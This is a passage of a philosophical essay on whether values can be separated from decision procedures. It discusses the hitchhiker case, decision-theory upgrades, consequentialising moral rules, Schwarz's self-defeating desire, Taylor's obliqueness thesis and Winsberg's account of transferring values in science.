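Barta prefers the selfish explanation because it makes fewer assumptions. Survivors must decide in a way that leads them to pay, whatever they value, so both explanations assume this. Only the caring explanation adds that they value Omega's gain for its own sake. Barta applies the same reasoning to parents. Natural selection acts like Omega, because people who didn't decide in a way that led them to look after children would leave few descendants. We could therefore describe loving parents as selfish agents with a decision procedure that survived selection. Barta adds that this description doesn't deny that their love is real.

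A reader called Perplexed preferred to keep ordinary decision theory and put morality in the utility function. Perplexed suggested that evolution gave people a dislike of breaking promises, and that hitchhikers pay because breaking one would bother them more than losing the money. Perplexed also objected that Barta's account needs constraints on decision procedures as well as utilities, and asked how anyone would measure the constraints. Barta answered that the hitchhiker in this version made no promise, so Perplexed would have to suppose that people value keeping promises they never made. Perplexed thought the version without a promise was too unrealistic to matter.

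Another reader complained that Barta never specified the decision theory. Barta replied that any theory would do if it led people to pay, including one on which they pay because they feel grateful or honour-bound, or fear hell. This reply weakens the argument from simplicity. If paying out of gratitude counts as having a suitable decision theory, the selfish explanation includes cases that look just like the caring one. The selfish explanation is also short only because it gives just the result of the decision procedure. To be complete, it would have to describe how the survivor gets from selfish values to paying, which could take more words than "cares about Omega".

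One reader suggested using other cases to decide between the explanations. Survivors presumably wouldn't send a cent to "Nomega", a similar predictor who was never at the scene. This suggests that they don't pay out of a general fondness for predictors, but they might still value paying whoever rescued them. When parents make sacrifices that their own parents never made, love is an easier explanation than anything like repayment. Observing more behaviour can therefore rule out particular combinations of values and decision procedure, though some utility function will always fit.

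### Changing the procedure and keeping the values

In *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, Dai uses the term "decision theory upgrade problem" for the difficulty of changing how one decides without losing one's values. A person may decide by combining several methods, such as repeating what has brought rewards, predicting consequences, asking what someone in their role would do, and following moral rules or ideals of character. If they replace some of these methods with a more rational one, they have to carry over the values that the old methods expressed, but they may never have stored those values as utilities.

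Suppose a nurse never looks at patients' records out of curiosity, because nurses don't do that. She decides to become more consequentialist, asks herself what results she wants, and concludes that she wants her patients to recover and nobody to suffer. Reading a neighbour's file would harm nobody if nobody found out, so her new procedure permits it when she is sure she won't be caught. Nothing in her old way of deciding shows whether she has lost a value, privacy, or only dropped a habit that served no purpose in such cases.

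People who switch from deciding by roles to deciding by consequences tend to assume that the part of them that predicts consequences already contains their real values. Dai isn't sure this is safe, because the switch doesn't seem very different from moving from consequences to updateless decision theory, where values more obviously need translating. One reader wrote that the assumption is almost always wrong and loses important values. When someone asked for an example, a later reader offered Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud. That is only one case, and it doesn't show whether he lost values by changing how he decided or never had them.

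Another reader proposed a test for upgrades. The agent lists some situations, weights each by importance, and scores how bad the new theory's choice is by the old theory's standards. It switches if the new theory is simpler by enough to outweigh the average loss. Suppose the nurse gives a weight of 0.6 to handing out medicines, 0.3 to breaking bad news and 0.1 to handling records, with losses of 0, 1 and 10. The average loss is 0.3 + 1 = 1.3. The test would reveal the problem with the records only if she thought to include them. It also penalizes departures from her old mistakes as much as departures from her old values, and she still has to decide how much simplicity is worth a loss of 1.3.

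A commenter also asked why an agent that had used its old decision theory to judge that theory inadequate couldn't use it to choose a replacement too. It might be able to if a single procedure fully controlled its decisions. But if the nurse would choose one replacement based on her sense of her role and another based on the consequences she predicts, she has no settled procedure for choosing between them.

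One reader thought that only consequentialism about states of the world was unsafe, and asked what value a function of whole histories could fail to capture. Such a function can capture any value as far as behaviour is concerned, because a history can include the nurse opening the file and even her reasons for doing so, and the function can penalise either. But to write the function, she must already know which histories are worse, and that was the problem. She could use Shah's function, which rewards whatever she would have done anyway, but any procedure that maximised it would copy her old choices exactly and so would not improve on them.

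### Turning a moral rule into a utility function

Moral rules are a good test of whether values can be expressed as utilities. Philosophers call the attempt to turn such rules into rankings of outcomes "consequentialising". They usually take the feature of an act that the rule forbids and count it as a bad feature of the outcome. For example, if a rule forbids breaking promises, outcomes that contain a broken promise get a lower value.

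Assigning values to outcomes and then maximising the total can conflict with a ban on killing one innocent person even to prevent two killings. Suppose Ann can kill one person, and if she doesn't, Bob will kill two. If each killing counts as −1, Ann's killing gives −1 and Bob's give −2, so a maximiser in Ann's place would kill. A larger penalty per killing makes no difference, because Bob's two killings would still count twice as much as Ann's one.

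The utility function has to differ between agents, even when they follow the same rule. If Ann assigns −10 to each killing she commits and −1 to each killing by someone else, then killing one person scores −10, while refusing and leaving Bob to kill two scores −2, so she refuses. Bob follows the same rule, so his function assigns −10 to each of his own killings and −1 to each of Ann's. He would rank the same two outcomes in the opposite order, because his two killings score −20 and her one scores −1.

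Even Ann's utility function doesn't ban killing absolutely, because she would kill one person to stop Bob from killing eleven. S. A. Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* restates an absolute ban on lying as an instruction that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. An infinite penalty violates continuity, so no ordinary utility function can represent this ban.

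The function must also depend on time. Suppose Ann has poisoned two people and can save them only by killing a third. A strict ban on killing forbids this, even though it would reduce the number of people she kills. Her function must therefore give more weight to a killing she commits now than to her other killings. But if the weights change with the date, she can prefer now what she will later refuse to do. Suppose she counts a killing as −10 if she commits it on the day she is deciding and −1 if she commits it on any other day. On Monday, she would rather kill one person on Tuesday (−1) than two on Wednesday (−2). On Tuesday she will refuse, because that killing now counts as −10. So on Monday she has a reason to make sure she can't refuse on Tuesday, unless her rule forbids that as well.

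These adjustments make the values hard to transfer to another agent. If an AI took over Ann's function exactly as written, it would count killings by Ann as −10 and killings by anyone else, including itself, as −1. It would kill nine people to stop Ann from killing one. To pass on her moral rule, Ann must tell the AI to replace "Ann" with "whoever is using this function" and to make a similar change to the date.

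### Brown's limits and Portmore's defence

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, worked out exactly when a moral theory amounts to choosing the best outcome. He takes an outcome to be a complete world and assumes that the agent has finitely many options. There is then a single complete ranking of worlds that fits the theory if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: which outcomes are right to choose doesn't depend on who is choosing.
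- No moral dilemmas: at least one option is always right.
- Dominance: if one option is right and another wrong in some choice, the wrong one is never right when the other is available.

The ban on killing fails agent neutrality. Brown considers ranking pairs of a world and a person instead of worlds alone, so that Ann and Bob can rank the same worlds differently. But such a ranking also has to compare one world from Ann's position with another from Bob's, and nobody's choices depend on that comparison. Many rankings therefore fit the theory equally well, and none of them identifies a single "good" that everyone should maximise. This matters for consequentialism as Brown defines it, but much less for whether Ann and Bob each have a utility function, since utilities were never comparable between people.

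Moral dilemmas are a more serious limit. If a theory absolutely forbids violating rights, and every available act violates one, then every option is wrong. But a complete ranking of finitely many options always puts at least one at the top. Martin Peterson has suggested a circular ranking, in which each option ranks below another. No utility function can represent a circular ranking, so a person with such a theory would have to give up either the utility function or the belief in moral dilemmas.

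Satisficing theories fail the dominance condition. In Brown's example, an option is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best one available.

| Well-being of the options | Lowest acceptable | Right options |
|---|---|---|
| 120, 100, 80 | 96 | 120 and 100 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100 and 80 |

The theory values well-being and accepts any option that provides at least 80% as much well-being as the best one available. In the choice that includes 120, it accepts 100 but not 80. If only the best options were right, this would show that 100 is better than 80, and 80 could not be right when the options are 100, 80 and 60. Yet the theory accepts 80 in that case. It is still easy to describe if we separate its values from its decision procedure. The example therefore counts against turning every difference between agents into a difference in utility, but it supports the separation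 thesis.

The philosopher Douglas Portmore defends consequentialising. In his Daily Nous guest post, *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, he recommends first telling agents how to rank the worlds they could bring about and then telling them to bring about the highest-ranked one. This applies the separation thesis to ethics. It would achieve little if we derived the ranking from the moral rule by putting every permitted act above every forbidden one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Portmore therefore recommends starting with separate judgements about what people ought to prefer and what they ought to do, and revising both until they agree.

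People do seem to make such separate judgements. Suppose a rescuer can save only one of two groups of drowning people, and a mother's child is in the smaller group. We may think the rescuer should save the larger group but the mother should hope the smaller one is saved. Portmore uses such preferences to explain why Abe shouldn't break a promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Abe has a special responsibility for his own actions, so he should prefer the outcome in which he keeps his word. Portmore grants that this method may not reproduce every verdict of the original theory, but he considers that acceptable if the result is more plausible overall.

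Critics object that this gets the explanation backwards. W. D. Ross thought broken promises were bad only because breaking promises is wrong. Christopher Howard adds that a ban on killing should rest on the value of the victim, whereas Portmore's account seems to rest it on the agent's wish for clean hands. Portmore replies that respect for the victim can come first and explain why the agent ought to prefer not to kill. This answers Howard, but Ross's objection still matters for anyone who wants to transfer an agent's values to a new decision procedure. If we have to consult the rule to find out how bad an outcome is, a list of utilities made from familiar cases won't determine what the new procedure should do in an unfamiliar one.

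A single ranking also can't capture some moral permissions. Suppose you have a severe headache and one aspirin, and a stranger has a mild headache. Many people think you may take the aspirin or give it away. You may still do either if your headache gets slightly worse, so the two options aren't tied. Consequentialisers handle the case with two rankings, one by everyone's welfare and one by the welfare of everyone except you, and forbid an act only if some alternative ranks higher on both. This keeps the values explicit but gives up a single utility function.

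### A desire not to maximise

The separation thesis also needs an exception for some values that refer to the decision rule. In *A desire that thwarts decision theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who likes apples but has a stronger desire not to maximise expected utility. Suppose an apple is worth 1, a banana is worth 0, and choosing an option that doesn't maximise expected utility is worth 2.

| If this maximises expected utility | Apple is worth | Banana is worth | Then this maximises it |
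|---|---|---|---|
| Only the apple | 1 | 2 | Only the banana |
| Only the banana | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 | Only the apple |
| Both | 1 | 0 | Only the apple |

Every line contradicts itself, so at least one of the options has no well-defined expected utility. Schwarz also considers someone whose only desire is to avoid maximising expected utility. Arguably, all of this person's options are equally good, so any choice maximises it and they can never get what they want.

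With these numbers, the contradiction arises only if the desire not to maximise is strong enough. If not maximising were worth only 0.5, the apple would be worth 1 and the banana 0.5, and the apple would consistently come out best. A desire to maximise expected utility causes a different problem. If maximising is worth 2, the apple is best on the assumption that it is best (3 against 0), and the banana is best on the assumption that the banana is best (2 against 1). The theory then gives two consistent answers and no basis for choosing between them.

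Such desires are rare, even among preferences about how to decide. Someone who likes to be spontaneous, for example, can prefer tossing a coin to calculating, because they can tell which they are doing without first knowing any expected utilities. But Schwarz's case shows that there are some values an agent can't hand over to a procedure that maximises expected utility.

### Values that change form as an agent becomes more capable

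Many AI researchers accept the orthogonality thesis, that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. This is easy to picture if goals and intelligence are separate parts of an agent. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argues that agents don't usually divide neatly into values that stay the same and beliefs that improve with intelligence.

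Taylor argues that exact maximisation takes too much computing in a complex environment, so agents with limited abilities use other methods, such as reinforcement learning, and their values will usually be far from a tidy utility function. If money pumps push very intelligent agents towards such a function, an agent's values will change form as it becomes more capable.

The claim about very intelligent agents is the weak point, since agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid many money pumps. The claim about limited agents is stronger. For example, nothing in a simple program that turns towards light determines whether a picture of a lamp would do just as well. A more capable successor has to settle that question, and several answers would fit the original program's behaviour equally well.

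Taylor makes a similar point about what human values could become after large changes in how agents understand the world. The values would need to be translated, and the translation would differ from the original. Taylor thinks this translation is harder than proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition assume. Even a formal definition of what humanity would want would be open to doubt, and the methods for estimating what it would want would leave some parameters free. Still, values need not change beyond recognition. An agent that wants to protect its children might keep that aim through many changes in its abilities, as long as it could still tell which beings were its children.

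### Handing over values in an envelope

Governments and scientists already try to transfer values between decision-makers. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, discusses proposals for scientists to disclose the values behind their advice, or for the public to give scientists values to work with. He argues that in practice nobody can "package" values for transfer.

Winsberg's main example is an expert who tells you whether you can cross the road before a truck arrives. The advice depends on how likely the expert thinks a collision is and on how bad it would be compared with staying where you are. Experts can't reliably tell how much each of these contributed to their judgement, and neither can anyone watching. He calls this entanglement. He agrees that beliefs and values are different, and claims only that we can't separate them in practice.

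He also points out that a choice reveals values only if we know the chooser's decision theory as well as their beliefs. Suppose someone is indifferent between a certain $25 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. Two descriptions fit:

- They maximise expected utility, and the utility of money is its square root. The $25 is worth 5, and so is the gamble, since half of 10 is 5.
- Every dollar is worth the same to them, and they follow Buchak's rule with r(p) = p². The gamble is worth 0.25 × 100 = 25.

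If we use the square-root utilities with Buchak's rule, the gamble has a utility of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, the same as $6.25. If we use the constant value per dollar with expected-utility maximisation, the gamble is worth $50. Both swaps change the person's attitude to the gamble, because each set of utilities was correct only for the decision rule we used to infer it.

Winsberg adds that scientific decisions depend on far more values than anyone could list. He describes a model of how a minimum price for alcohol would affect health in South Africa. The model divided drinkers into five groups by wealth. With ten groups, it could have shown whether money would move from the very poorest to people slightly better off. Someone who thought such a transfer terrible would want ten groups, while someone who cared much more about the lives saved might prefer five, to keep attention on the health benefits.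 The choice could also depend on how much each person discounts the future, and it was one of many choices in the model. An instruction such as "protect the poor" wouldn't settle how many groups to use, because the modellers would need to know how much to protect them and what to give up in return.

Approximate transfer is often good enough, though Winsberg makes a good case against exact transfer. Suppose the expert thinks being hit is 1,234 times as bad as getting across is good, and you think it is 1,269 times as bad. The expert should tell you to cross if the chance of being hit is below 1 in 1,235, while your own limit would be 1 in 1,270. The advice is wrong for you only if the chance is between these limits. Winsberg himself says that knowing an expert's values would help you decide whether to trust the advice. He also calls entanglement nearly self-evident and offers little direct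 evidence of how badly people understand their own judgements. Approximation is riskier in a large model, where many small differences can add up. For such cases, he suggests that scientists could involve the public in the decisions, though he admits that the scientists would find it hard to explain the options neutrally.

### What separation makes possible

The strongest reason to separate values from procedures is that engineers and theorists can then use one theory of choice for every goal, instead of starting again for each. Schwarz begins from the ideal that a decision theory should leave people free to want wealth, wisdom, other people's good or anything else. A navigation program can use the same search method to find the fastest route, the cheapest or the one with the fewest hills. Good's proof that free information never harms an expected-utility maximiser holds for all utility functions.

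Arguments about which decision procedure is better also assume that values are at least partly separate from the procedure. When Barta says that hitchhikers who pay do better, he judges both kinds of hitchhiker by the same standard, their own survival. Dai's worry about losing values in an upgrade likewise assumes that the values could have survived it. We need a standard that stays fixed while the procedure changes to say that someone now decides better or has lost something, rather than just that they decide differently.

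Writing values down separately makes them easier to inspect and criticise. If a system's aim is explicit, people can notice before it acts that the aim counts only killings by Ann, or that it ignores privacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar consequentialises his moral theory so that he can apply decision theory to it when the facts are uncertain. Suppose a guard may shoot an attacker but not an innocent person. If stopping an attacker is worth 10 and shooting an innocent person −100, the guard may shoot only if the chance of innocence is below 1 in 11. The original rule gives no such limit, but it doesn't supply the −100 either, and with −20 the limit would be 1 in 3. Lazar's method is useful because it shows that the guard has to judge how bad shooting an innocent person is compared with the value of stopping an attacker, although it doesn't settle that judgement.

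A utility function can include the value of deciding in a particular way. The mother with one treat can value tossing a coin, and the nurse can value acting as a good nurse would. Having these values doesn't require them to calculate before each act. Some results are harder to get by aiming at them, as in Brown's example of getting to sleep. An AI given the nurse's values might therefore conclude that it would serve them best by letting her keep deciding for herself.
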